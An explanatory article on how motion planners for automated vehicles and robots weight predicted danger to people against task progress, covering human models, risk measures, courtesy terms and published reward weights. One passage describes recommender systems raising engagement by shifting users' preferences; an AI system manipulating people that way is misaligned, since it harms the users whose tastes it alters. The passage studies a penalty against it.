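# Weighting safety in planners that optimise around a learned model of a human

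## How does a machine plan around a prediction of what a person will do?

Automated cars, and robots that work near people, often choose their actions by optimisation. A planner compares possible courses of action and picks the one with the best score. To score a course of action, the planner needs a forecast of where the people nearby will be over the next few seconds. This forecast comes from a human model, a function that predicts what a person will do next. The score combines task utility, which rewards progress, speed and comfort, with a safety term that penalises predicted danger to people. The planner multiplies the safety term by a number called the safety weight before adding it to the score. Most of the research on this arrangement comes from automated driving.

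Suppose an automated car on a highway has to move one lane to the left, where a human driver is travelling a little behind it. The car can merge ahead of the driver, which works if the driver brakes slightly, or wait and merge behind. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner for situations like this, and a poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares the two outcomes. The car ends up behind if the planner treats the driver as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead if the planner includes the driver's likely response, because it then expects the driver to brake.

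### The planning loop

Planners of this kind commonly use a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which the planner plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first, observes the result and plans again. In the merging scene, sensors measure the position, heading and speed of both cars, along with the lane boundaries. The planner generates candidate plans, each a sequence of steering and acceleration commands. It uses a model of the car's own motion to turn each candidate into a path, and the human model to predict the other driver's path. It scores the two paths together, adding up task utility and weighted danger at every time step, and picks the best candidate. The car executes only the first command of that plan. A fraction of a second later, the sensors measure again and the planner repeats the calculation from the new positions.

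A planner's horizon is how far ahead it looks. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the dissertation that sets out the 2016 method in full, Sadigh (2017) gives two reasons for keeping the horizon short: computing a complete policy for every eventuality is intractable, and the sensors have a limited range anyway.

Recent systems differ mainly in how they search. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from Bosch and the University of Freiburg that looks four seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. It starts from five rough manoeuvres, such as an early lane change, a late one, or keeping the lane at a given speed. For each manoeuvre, it draws 24 variations, keeps the best six, and draws new variations around those. It does this for ten rounds, scoring 1,200 candidates in a single planning cycle. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive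 Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) instead perturbs its previous plan at random, scores every perturbed version, and blends the versions into one plan, with weights that shrink exponentially as the scores get worse.

### Planning through the person's response

The older habit in automated driving was to predict where other drivers would go and then stay out of their way. Sadigh and colleagues considered the resulting behaviour defensive and hard for others to read. Their alternative makes the driver's future actions a function of the car's plan:

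u_R∗ = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H∗(x, u_R))

Here the state x consists of the two cars' current positions, headings and speeds. The robot car's sequence of steering and acceleration commands over the horizon is u_R, and the human driver's is u_H. The robot's total reward over the horizon is R_R, which includes a weighted term for collision avoidance. The sequence the human would carry out, starting from x, if the robot car executed u_R is u_H∗(x, u_R). The plan the robot car adopts is u_R∗.

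A second optimisation supplies the human's response:

u_H∗(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

R_H is the human reward, a score that represents what the driver cares about. So the planner solves a smaller problem as part of its own: it finds the response to the car's actions that would suit the driver best.

Sadigh deliberately simplifies the interaction by having the car lead and the human follow. In a real encounter each party may try to influence the other, which makes it a game. Sadigh does not solve it as one, arguing that the computation is prohibitive and that people do not work out game-theoretic equilibria while driving. The formulation also assumes that the human fully knows the car's plan over the horizon, which Sadigh justifies by arguing that a few seconds is short enough for a driver to extrapolate. Sadigh concedes that the model would not work well in adversarial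 situations.

The way the planner improves a candidate plan shows where influence enters. It computes how the robot's reward changes with a small change in the robot's commands, and that change has two parts:

dR_R/du_R = (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H∗/∂u_R) + ∂R_R/∂u_R

The last term is the direct effect, such as the car getting closer to the lane it needs. The product before it is the indirect effect through the driver, which is how much the driver's actions would shift times the value of that shift to the robot. If nudging left makes the predicted driver brake and open a gap, the planner includes the value of the gap in the value of the nudge. The planner computes the driver's sensitivity, ∂u_H∗/∂u_R, from the second derivatives of R_H, not from measurements of how this particular driver reacts.

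Everything then hangs on R_H, which the designers obtain by inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the objective a person seems to pursue from recordings of what they do. Sadigh writes the human reward at each moment as w · φ, where φ is a list of hand-chosen features and w a list of weights. The features cover distance from the road edges, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car. The method assumes that a driver's actions are noisily optimal, so that better-scoring behaviour is exponentially more likely:

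P(u_H | x, w) ∝ exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H))

It then searches for the weights w that make the recorded driving most probable. Sadigh's recordings came from a single driver in a simulator, surrounded by automated cars on precomputed routes, so the model used one person's weights for every driver.

In a user study, ten licensed drivers tried the planner using a steering wheel, pedals and a top-down view of the road. In three scenarios, Sadigh compared a car that had an ordinary reward (avoid collisions, keep up speed) with a car that was also rewarded for making the human slow down, move to the left or right, or go first at an intersection. All three effects were strongly statistically significant. In the first scenario, the car merged in front of people and they braked, though their speeds did not match those of a simulated driver that followed the human model exactly. The study is good evidence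 that such a planner can change people's driving in the direction it predicts, but weak evidence about safety, since the outcomes it tested were speed, lateral position and crossing order, in a simple simulator with one human driver at a time.

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov had 20 people merge in virtual reality with a car run by the controller from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the journal version of Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' work. They had to re-tune the reward weights for the new vehicle dynamics and scenario. The participants believed that they were always driving against each other. Collisions occurred in 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% of trials between humans. The difference was not statistically significant, and 14 collisions in all are too few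 to support a firm conclusion. Drivers spent significantly more time watching the automated car than a human-driven one, and they reported feeling safe less often by the end of the merge with it. One participant said that a car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

### Kinds of human model

Sadigh's planner models the human driver as a reward-maximiser. This kind of model can predict a response to any plan the car might consider, including plans that appear in no recording, because the planner can always calculate which response would score best. The prediction is only as accurate as the assumption that the driver maximises that reward. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt a driver model of this type from an existing controller and compared it with natural human driving. The model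 showed the correct tactical behaviour (roughly, the right choice of manoeuvre) in only 40% of its predictions. This result covers one replicated model, but few designers of such controllers had compared their driver models with human driving at all.

A neural network fitted to recorded behaviour reproduces regularities in the data without assuming what motivates people. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained one at the automated-driving company Waymo on 19 million scenes, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. From two seconds of history, it predicts the next 15 seconds as a set of possible paths, with a probability for each path and a margin of uncertainty around every point. The planners of Distelzweig and colleagues and Mustafa and colleagues both use SMART, a network that cuts motion into short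 pieces and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Each vehicle's next piece depends on what all the vehicles have just done. Tolstaya and colleagues point out that genuine interactions are rare in most driving datasets. This limits the value of a large dataset, because a network learns little about merges from hours of lane keeping.

The simplest option is a hand-built rule. The standard example is the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula that *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) gives as

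a = a_max · [1 − (v / v_des)⁴ − (d_des / d)²]

where a is the driver's acceleration, a_max its upper limit, v the current speed, v_des the speed the driver would like, d the distance to the vehicle in front and d_des the distance the driver would like. The desired distance grows with speed and with the rate at which the gap is closing. On an empty road the driver accelerates towards v_des and then holds it. When the gap shrinks below what the driver would like, the last term takes over and the driver brakes.

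The formula leaves out a car that is still in the next lane, so it needs an addition to handle merging. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) projects the merging car into the target lane as a virtual vehicle, and the driver behind reacts to it. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) adds a number c for how cooperative the driver is. The driver makes room if the merging car's time to the merge point is less than c times the driver's own, so the value of c can affect whether merging ahead looks safe. Say the merging car is three seconds away and the driver four. With c = 1 the threshold is four seconds, so the driver yields. With c = 0.5 it drops to two seconds, and the driver carries on as if the merging car were not there.

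Rules like this have few parameters, so a planner can estimate them while driving, but the rules are crude. Scarì and colleagues note that simple reward-maximisers and the Intelligent Driver Model are both known to misrepresent how people drive.

### Marginal and conditional prediction

Whether the prediction depends on the machine's plan matters more for what follows than the kind of model used. A conditional prediction takes the machine's future plan as an input, while a marginal prediction does not. Tolstaya and colleagues phrase the conditional question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They write the marginal prediction as p(s_B), the probability that the other driver takes path s_B, and the conditional prediction as p(s_B | s_A), the probability of that path given the car's path s_A.

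In the merging scene, a marginal model will probably forecast that the driver holds a steady speed, as drivers in the next lane mostly do. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, describe such models as averaging over whatever the others might do. The planner uses this one forecast to evaluate both candidate plans. Because the driver never slows down in the forecast, the predicted danger of merging ahead is high, and the planner chooses to wait. In dense traffic, it rejects every gap for the same reason and may never merge, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that more accurate forecasting cannot solve this problem, because the forecast still would not depend on the car's plan.

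With conditional prediction, the model forecasts the driver's response to each candidate manoeuvre separately. It predicts that the driver will hold speed if the automated car waits, but brake if the car merges ahead, either because the modelled human reward favours avoiding a crash or because drivers in the recordings usually braked when somebody moved in front of them. The predicted braking opens a gap and lowers the predicted danger, so the gain in progress can be enough for the planner to choose the merge. That plan depends on the car's influence over the driver, even though no engineer programmed the planner to make the driver brake. Mustafa and colleagues warn that this can bias a planner towards aggression, since it plans on the assumption that others will yield.

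Conditional forecasts take more computation because, in principle, every candidate plan needs a new one. SMART's piece-by-piece structure makes this easier, since the planner can overwrite the car's own pieces with the planned path and have the network continue everybody else's. Distelzweig and colleagues reduce the work further by making only five forecasts, one per rough manoeuvre. They assume that other drivers respond to what a car is evidently trying to do and not to its exact path. A penalty keeps each refined plan close to the manoeuvre used for its forecast.

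Conditioning has a real benefit, but a narrower one than the argument for it would lead us to expect. In the Waymo work, it cut the average prediction error by about 10%, although that test gave the network the path the other vehicle actually took, and the network cannot distinguish one car causing another to slow from both slowing for the same traffic light. Distelzweig and colleagues ran a closed-loop test, in which simulated traffic reacts as the car drives, and changed only the type of forecast the planner used. In 30 lane-change scenes, replacing conditional forecasts with marginal ones from the same network lowered the progress score by about six points out of 100 and did not change the safety scores. On a broader set of difficult scenes, marginal forecasts did as well as conditional ones. Even assuming that every vehicle keeps its current velocity lowered the overall score by less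 than four points in the lane changes. Conditioning therefore mostly improved progress, in scenes where the car needed somebody to make room.

### The person in the score

Under either type of forecast, the safety term depends on the person's predicted behaviour. In R_R(x, u_R, u_H∗(x, u_R)), the real driver in the next lane appears only through x, the current positions and speeds. All later behaviour comes from the human model's prediction. Suppose the model forecasts that the driver will brake and leave a 15-metre gap, but the real driver is reading a message and holds speed. The planner calculates the danger of merging into a 15-metre gap, and the safety weight multiplies that figure.

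Better information about the driver improves the forecast, but it doesn't change what the planner scores, and the plan still rests on an estimate. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues extended the method to estimate a driver's style or attention during the encounter, and Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, shows a car that does not merge ahead when it detects a distracted driver. Replanning accounts for what the real driver does at the next observation, but by then the car may already be crossing the lane line.

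## How is safety written into the planner's objective?

The planners described so far score a plan with some version of this sum:

score = Σ_t [ U(m_t, u_t) − λ · D(m_t, h_t) ]

The sum runs over the time steps t of the horizon. At step t, m_t is the machine's state, u_t is its command, and h_t is the human model's prediction of the person's state. U is task utility, D is the predicted danger and λ is the safety weight. Many engineers reverse the signs and minimise the sum instead, which is equivalent.

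Because the score is a sum, more danger at one moment can be offset by less at another. Ten steps with a danger of 0.1 count the same as one step with a danger of 1, although the single close pass may be the one that hurts somebody. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a simulated driving task with two collision features, one for the average closeness of the two cars over the whole trajectory and one for their closeness at the moment they are nearest.

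### Measures of danger

Designers have many choices for D, and each choice treats some dangerous situations as harmless. Two drivers behind an automated car show the differences. A tailgater follows 8 metres behind at exactly the car's speed. A speeder is 30 metres behind and closing at 15 metres per second.

A common choice is a Gaussian bump centred on the other car. The driving task in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* uses

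D = exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²))

where Δx is the distance between the cars across the road and Δy the distance along it, in the simulator's own units. The value is 1 when the cars coincide and falls smoothly towards 0, faster sideways than lengthways. The smoothness helps a planner that improves its plan in small steps, because the slope shows which way is safer. The driver model in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* has a bump of this type, measured between the centres of the vehicles. Its designers set the shape by a grid search on the first 15 recordings and then used the same shape for every driver.

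The bump depends only on the cars' positions. With a width of 10 metres, D = exp(−(d/10)²) at distance d, so the tailgater scores 0.53 and the speeder 0.0001, although the speeder will arrive in two seconds. The planner also scores later steps, where the speeder's score should rise, provided the human model predicts that they keep approaching.

Another option is a squared penalty on any gap g that falls below a safe distance d_safe:

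D = max(0, d_safe − g)²

With a safe distance of 20 metres, the tailgater's penalty is 144 and the speeder's is zero. The first metre of shortfall adds 1 to the penalty and the tenth adds 19, so the planner avoids deep intrusions much more strongly than shallow ones. Extra room beyond the safe distance has no value. The speeder again gets no penalty because the formula ignores closing speed, unless the designer makes d_safe depend on it.

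Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, addresses this. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the scores used to train driving systems by trial and error, and they consider that the same weaknesses affect the objectives of conventional planners. They describe a penalty that is a function of time to collision, often its inverse, below some threshold and zero above it. They prefer this to plain distance because a short time to collision distinguishes situations that need an immediate response. The speeder's time to collision is two seconds, but the tailgater's is infinite because the gap isn't closing, so this measure treats a gap of 8 metres at motorway speed as perfectly safe until the car in front brakes.

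The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty whenever the predicted paths overlap. The merging planner in *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) subtracts 1,000,000 for a collision. Its other terms are far smaller: 200 times the squared distance from the centre of the target lane, and 100 times a measure of harsh acceleration and sideways speed. The planner predicts collisions partly by using a classifier, trained on recorded traffic, that estimates how likely the other driver is to yield.

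Abouelazm and colleagues object that a fixed collision penalty is the same for a low-speed scrape as for a high-speed impact with pedestrians, and that a near miss scores as well as passing at a safe distance. One fix they describe multiplies the penalty by (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed at impact. They recommend a collision penalty that depends on severity and on who is hit, combined with a continuous term such as time to collision.

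All of these measures take a single predicted path for the other person. With a human model that gives several possible paths, like Waymo's, the planner can calculate a collision probability:

P(collision | plan) = Σ_k p_k · P(collision | plan, path k)

where p_k is the probability of path k. Suppose the driver in the merging scene yields with probability 0.9 and holds speed with probability 0.1, and merging ahead leads to a collision in half of the cases where the driver holds speed. The collision probability is then 0.05.

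Some planners average the predicted paths first and measure danger against the average. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) explains that this can mislead because the average may run between the real possibilities and match no likely future. If a pedestrian is about to step round a puddle to the left or to the right, the average path goes through the puddle, and a robot that keeps clear of it moves onto one of the paths the pedestrian might take. The planner in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the average predicted position for its headway and side-distance terms but accounts for uncertainty in a separate collision term.

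A collision probability does not measure how bad the collision would be. It is also very sensitive to the human model's confidence. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1 to the human holding speed, the predicted collision probability for merging ahead falls tenfold.

### A complete example: seven terms for a truck

Real objectives combine several such terms. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, publish one with its constants. Their planner, developed at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Group, drives a truck on a simulated three-lane highway among vehicles that react to it. Every 0.2 seconds it chooses an acceleration and decides whether to change lane. It minimises a cost, which adds up seven terms at each step:

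| Term | Cost at each step | Depends on predicted traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 × (speed − 25 m/s)² | No |
| Acceleration | 1 × acceleration² | No |
| Lane change | 10, once per manoeuvre | No |
| Cooldown | 30 for another lane change soon afterwards | No |
| Left lane | 2 × number of lanes from the right | No |
| Safety | 1,000 × (shortfall below the safe distance)² | Yes |
| Collision | 100,000,000 | Yes |

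The safe distance is 5 metres plus two seconds of travel, which makes 55 metres at the reference speed of 25 metres per second. If the planner predicts a gap of 50 metres to the vehicle ahead, holding that speed leaves a shortfall of 5 metres and adds a penalty of 25,000 per step. At 22 metres per second, the safe distance shrinks to 49 metres, so the safety penalty disappears and the speed term adds a penalty of 9. The planner therefore slows the truck. During a lane change, it applies the same safety penalty to the gap behind the truck in the new lane.

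The collision penalty applies when the predicted gap in front closes completely. It also applies when a lane change would put the truck too close to a faster vehicle behind for that vehicle to slow down in time, even at its maximum deceleration. The rear check therefore assumes that the driver behind reacts and brakes as hard as the vehicle allows. If only an emergency stop by that driver could prevent a crash, the lane change incurs the safety penalty for the short rear gap but not the collision penalty of 100 million.

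The traffic forecast follows a hand-built rule in which every vehicle keeps its current acceleration and stays in its lane. The forecast places a vehicle that is already changing lanes in both lanes, which stops the truck from moving into a gap that is about to close. Hamze and colleagues also tested a forecast in which vehicles react to the one in front, but the simpler rule predicted positions better over the one second they examined.

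They widen the safe distance to allow for uncertainty:

d_robust = d_safe + z · σ_i

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of a vehicle's predicted position i steps ahead, and z is the number of standard deviations needed for a chosen level of confidence (about 1.64 for 95%). The margin grows with i, so the planner leaves more room at later steps. But σ_i includes only sensor noise (errors in the measured position, speed and acceleration) carried forward in time. The margin therefore doesn't account for a driver who brakes sharply just after a measurement, even if that measurement was perfect.

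With the same seven terms and weights, the truck drove very differently depending on how far ahead the planner looked. With a horizon of one step, it crashed in 86 of 100 simulated runs. It held 25 metres per second until it was too late to avoid a collision, because the benefit of braking came after the one step the planner considered. With two steps, it never crashed. Adding a learned estimate of the costs beyond the horizon eliminated collisions even with one step. The best version used that estimate with a three-step horizon and averaged a cost of 329 per step, of which 309 came from the safety term and 15 from the speed term. That safety cost corresponds to a root-mean-square shortfall of only about half a metre from the safe distance, so the safety term can dominate the total even when the truck stays close to that distance.

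### From a spread of forecasts to one number

The truck's margin is one way to handle uncertainty. When the human model supplies a full set of possible futures, each plan has a range of possible dangers, and the planner has to reduce that range to a single number before it can rank the plans. Planners usually take the average, weighting each danger by its probability. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that passengers would be reassured to hear that a car does not crash on average. The opposite choice is to use the worst case, but they point out that a car planning to rule out every crash would never leave the garage.

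Conditional value at risk lies between these extremes. It is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes:

CVaR_q(D) = the average of D over the worst fraction q of outcomes

With q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

Suppose the human model produces 100 equally likely forecasts for the merging scene. If the car merges ahead, 95 forecasts give a danger of 0, four give 20, and one, in which the driver fails to notice the car, gives 100. If the car merges behind, it has to slow down in its own lane, so 90 forecasts give a danger of 2 and the other ten give 12.

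| Scoring rule | Merge ahead | Merge behind | Safer plan by this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.8 | 3 | Ahead |
| Average of worst 50% | 3.6 | 4 | Ahead |
| Average of worst 20% | 9 | 7 | Behind |
| Average of worst 5% | 36 | 12 | Behind |
| Worst case | 100 | 12 | Behind |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but the ranking changes when q drops below 40%, so the designer's choice of q in effect determines the manoeuvre.

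Averaging over any ordinary tail, such as the worst 5%, gives the cautious answer in this example, but not in every case. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) considers a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Danger is measured as the squared speed at impact. If the car keeps its speed, a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.001, in which case the danger is 225. Gentle braking lowers that danger to 175 but raises the probability of someone stepping out to 0.01, because some pedestrians think the slowing car is giving way. Keeping speed therefore has the lower average danger, 0.225 against 1.75, but the higher worst case. Conditional value at risk is lower for gentle braking only when q is below about 0.13%. Even averaged over the worst 1% of outcomes, the danger is lower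 for keeping speed, at 22.5 against 175.

The probabilities in this example are invented, but they show how much the answer can depend on the human model. Nearly all the predicted danger of braking comes from the assumption that a pedestrian will respond to it by crossing 0.9% of the time. Without that assumption, gentle braking would be less dangerous in both the average and the worst case. Wongpiromsarn also considers two actions that remove the collision danger entirely. Stopping hard reduces comfort and disrupts traffic flow, while moving a metre sideways compromises lane keeping.

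Some other ways of summarising the spread of outcomes in one number can rank a clearly worse plan ahead of a better one. Value at risk is the level of danger that outcomes exceed with no more than a chosen probability, and it ignores how far they exceed it. Majumdar and Pavone compare a plan whose danger is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with one whose danger is 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. If the chosen probability is 0.3, value at risk is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so the second ranks as safer. Adding the variance to the average, a popular method in robotics, can also rank plans wrongly. Suppose that in four equally likely situations one plan's danger is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another's is 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first plan is never more dangerous, but it gets a worse score, 3.75 against 3.44, because its outcomes are more spread out.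 The average, the worst case and conditional value at risk all avoid both mistakes.

Conditional value at risk can also make a planner inconsistent when it replans. A planner that applies the measure to a plan's total cost can reject the plan as too risky now, even though it would accept the same plan at the next step whatever happened in between. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time and nesting the results, which restores consistency but makes the final number harder to interpret.

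Some recent driving planners use tail scoring. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies conditional value at risk to the shortfall below a safe gap. To save computation, its planner checks safety at only ten moments, close together at first and ten time steps apart by the end, so it could miss a brief close pass late in the plan. A more important limitation, shared by every tail measure, is that the worst 5% of forecasts come from the human model's own predictions, and the model has the least training data on rare behaviour.

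### Costs to the person other than a collision

A plan can involve no predicted danger and still treat somebody badly. When the predicted driver brakes to let the automated car in, D stays low, and nothing in the score records that the driver had to brake. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe that as planners have become better at optimising around people, their behaviour has gone from too conservative to too aggressive. They add a courtesy term to the car's cost:

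C_R = C_self + λ_c · max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and destination. C_H is the cost to the human driver if the car carries out its plan, calculated from the human model, and C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have in an alternative situation. λ_c is the courtesy weight. Subtracting C_alt avoids penalising the car for delays it did not cause. Taking the maximum with zero gives the car no reward for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative.

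Sun and colleagues try three alternatives: the automated car is absent, it does everything it can to help the human driver, or it carries on as before. The choice matters when the driver wants to turn right onto the road as the automated car approaches along it. If the alternative is that the car carries on as before, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car incurs no courtesy penalty by going first, and it does so. With either of the other alternatives, it slows and lets the driver turn.

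In their simulated lane changes, raising λ_c made the car leave a larger gap when it merged ahead of the human driver, who then braked less. When the driver started out slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind. At an intersection, the courteous car waited in the middle until the driver had passed, whereas the car without the courtesy term turned left immediately and forced the driver to brake.

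A high weight also produced a manoeuvre that the designers had not programmed. An obstruction blocked the automated car's lane, so it had to borrow the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. Another car was waiting behind the automated car. The automated car backed up to keep that car out of the oncoming driver's way, then completed its own manoeuvre after the driver had passed. The formula extends courtesy only to the driver whose cost it includes, so the car behind received none. Sun and colleagues concede that such behaviour may not be practical on real roads.

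These simulations assume that the car knows the driver's cost function, so they show how the courtesy term changes plans but not whether real drivers would feel better treated. Some evidence from real traffic comes from 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian interstate. Sun and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to fit cost functions with and without the term to 100 of them, then tested the results on the other 53. The cost function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to the recorded ones. They still describe the trade-off between courtesy and selfishness as difficult to set, and they doubt that copying human drivers would solve this, since people may not drive the way we want automated cars to drive.

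A recommender system that optimises against a learned model of its users raises a similar problem, because it can increase engagement by changing what people like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise this. They represent each item and each user's preferences as lists of numbers, and engagement is high when the two match. Their objective adds up three versions of engagement:

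E[ r(u_t) + ν₁ · r(u_0) + ν₂ · r(u_t^rnd) ]

All three terms value the items the user chose. The first, r(u_t), uses the user's preferences at time t, r(u_0) uses their initial preferences, and r(u_t^rnd) uses the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender, which stands in for natural change. The weights are ν₁ and ν₂. If the recommender has shifted the user's tastes, the chosen items score well on the current preferences and badly on the other two. With equal weights, the objective equals engagement, which is the first term, minus a third of the gap between it and each of the other terms.

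Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, designed so that a recommender would benefit from shifting their preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Engagement judged by the users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the sum of all three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The drop in engagement is the more useful result, because the penalised recommender was trained on the sum and so was expected to increase it. They compared only no penalty with equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show how behaviour changes at weights in between.

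Those recommenders were trained on the simulated users themselves. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on a user model learned from past interactions, as a company would have to. The penalty still worked. On the true simulated users, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two recommenders correctly and was nearly right about the penalised one, but its estimate for the unpenalised one was more than twice the true value.

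## What does the weight on the safety term mean?

The safety weight is an exchange rate: it sets how much task utility the planner gives up to reduce predicted danger by one unit. Take the merging scene again, with a human model whose probabilities are correct. Merging ahead is worth 10 units of task utility and carries a collision probability of 0.02. Waiting is worth 6 and carries no risk. If the danger D is the collision probability, the two scores are

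merge ahead: 10 − 0.02 · λ

wait: 6

The planner merges ahead only if doing so scores higher than waiting, which requires λ to be below 4/0.02 = 200. With λ = 1,000, merging ahead scores −10, so the planner waits.

By the same arithmetic, the planner accepts an extra collision probability of up to ΔU/λ for a gain of ΔU in task utility. For the 4 units at stake here, that limit is 8% at a weight of 50, 2% at a weight of 200, and 0.4% at a weight of 1,000. At a weight of a million, it is still four in a million, so a fleet that made a million merges at that limit would have four extra collisions on average. Raising the weight lowers the risk that the planner will take for a given benefit, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

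If the human model gets the probability wrong, the planner applies the designer's price to the wrong risk.

### The risk that published scores accept

Few designers state how much risk their weights allow, but anyone with the full score can work it out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test for this and applies it to the rewards used in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The test also works for a planner's score.

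It compares three trips. In one the car stays parked, in another it reaches its destination, and in the third it drives well until it crashes halfway. Let G be the total score of a trip. The test finds the success probability p at which setting off scores the same, on average, as staying parked:

G_parked = p · G_success + (1 − p) · G_crash

Solving for p gives

p = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash)

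At this indifference point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the route. Therefore

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length in km

The weight on the safety term determines how often a car can crash before it scores worse than a parked one. A lower weight allows more frequent crashes.

One of the reward functions Knox and colleagues examined comes from a 2018 system for getting through intersections. It gives 1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. They assume a 20-metre route that takes four seconds, so a successful trip scores 0.8 and a crash halfway scores −10.1. A car that stays put until the 20-second time limit scores −1. The indifference point is a success probability of p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which means roughly five successful crossings per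 crash and 0.11 km per collision. Even with a collision penalty ten times the reward for crossing, a car that crashes every 110 metres scores the same on average as one that never sets off.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for facts missing from the papers. Nine of the ten rewards, published between 2017 and 2020, allowed the calculation. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to the drive that ends in a crash than to staying parked, so parking was never the better option, however high the crash rate. The other two were the intersection reward and one for driving through crowds, which was the strictest at about 1 km per collision.

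For comparison, they took police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most, and multiplied the risk by 37 to represent driving over the legal alcohol limit. This gives roughly one collision every 2,000 km. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often. For the intersection reward to require driving as safe as the drunk teenager's, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

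The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and the reward figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but neither could plausibly account for a factor of 2,000. One of the seven lenient rewards came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road standards. More importantly, the test measures how much crash risk a reward permits, which can differ from how the car drives. All nine rewards give a successful trip a higher score than a crash, so a system that can drive safely still scores higher by doing so. That limit matters when the car cannot remove the risk and has to choose between taking it and waiting, as in the merging scene.

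Designers of learning systems may keep the collision penalty low because an untrained system crashes constantly, and under a heavy penalty it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a reasonably good driving policy, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The reason for a low penalty does not apply to a planner that optimises a fixed score with a ready-made human model, because such a planner does not have to crash to learn.

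The survey describes research systems that are now several years old. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues still found collision penalties that designers had set by hand, and they note that no existing vehicle safety standard defines safety in a form that a reward function could use. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. Counting only these terms, and scoring a parked car at zero, a car that arrives three times for every five pedestrians or cyclists it hits scores the same as one that stays parked. The training method may restrict risk in other ways, so this ratio may not describe how the finished system drives.

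*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) offers a check that designers can run before training. It represents the reward and the vehicle as a system of states and uses software to verify that no part of the reward can increase once an unsafe situation occurs. If the check passes, progress and comfort cannot make up for the penalty. These individual examples cannot show whether driving rewards in general have become stricter since 2021.

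### Why the number alone says little

The indifference test needs the whole score because the weight by itself has no fixed meaning. Most obviously, it depends on the units. The truck planner described earlier has a safety weight of 1,000 on the squared shortfall in metres. If its designers had measured the shortfall in feet, a weight of about 93 would produce the same driving. Multiplying every term in a score by ten also leaves the plans unchanged, although it makes the safety weight ten times larger.

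The horizon also changes the exchange rate. Suppose merging ahead gains one unit per second, which produces the 4-unit advantage over a four-second horizon. Over eight seconds the advantage grows to 8 units, but the collision probability stays at 0.02 because the risk comes from the first moments of the merge. The threshold rises from 200 to 400, so a planner with a safety weight of 300 would wait under the shorter horizon and merge under the longer one.

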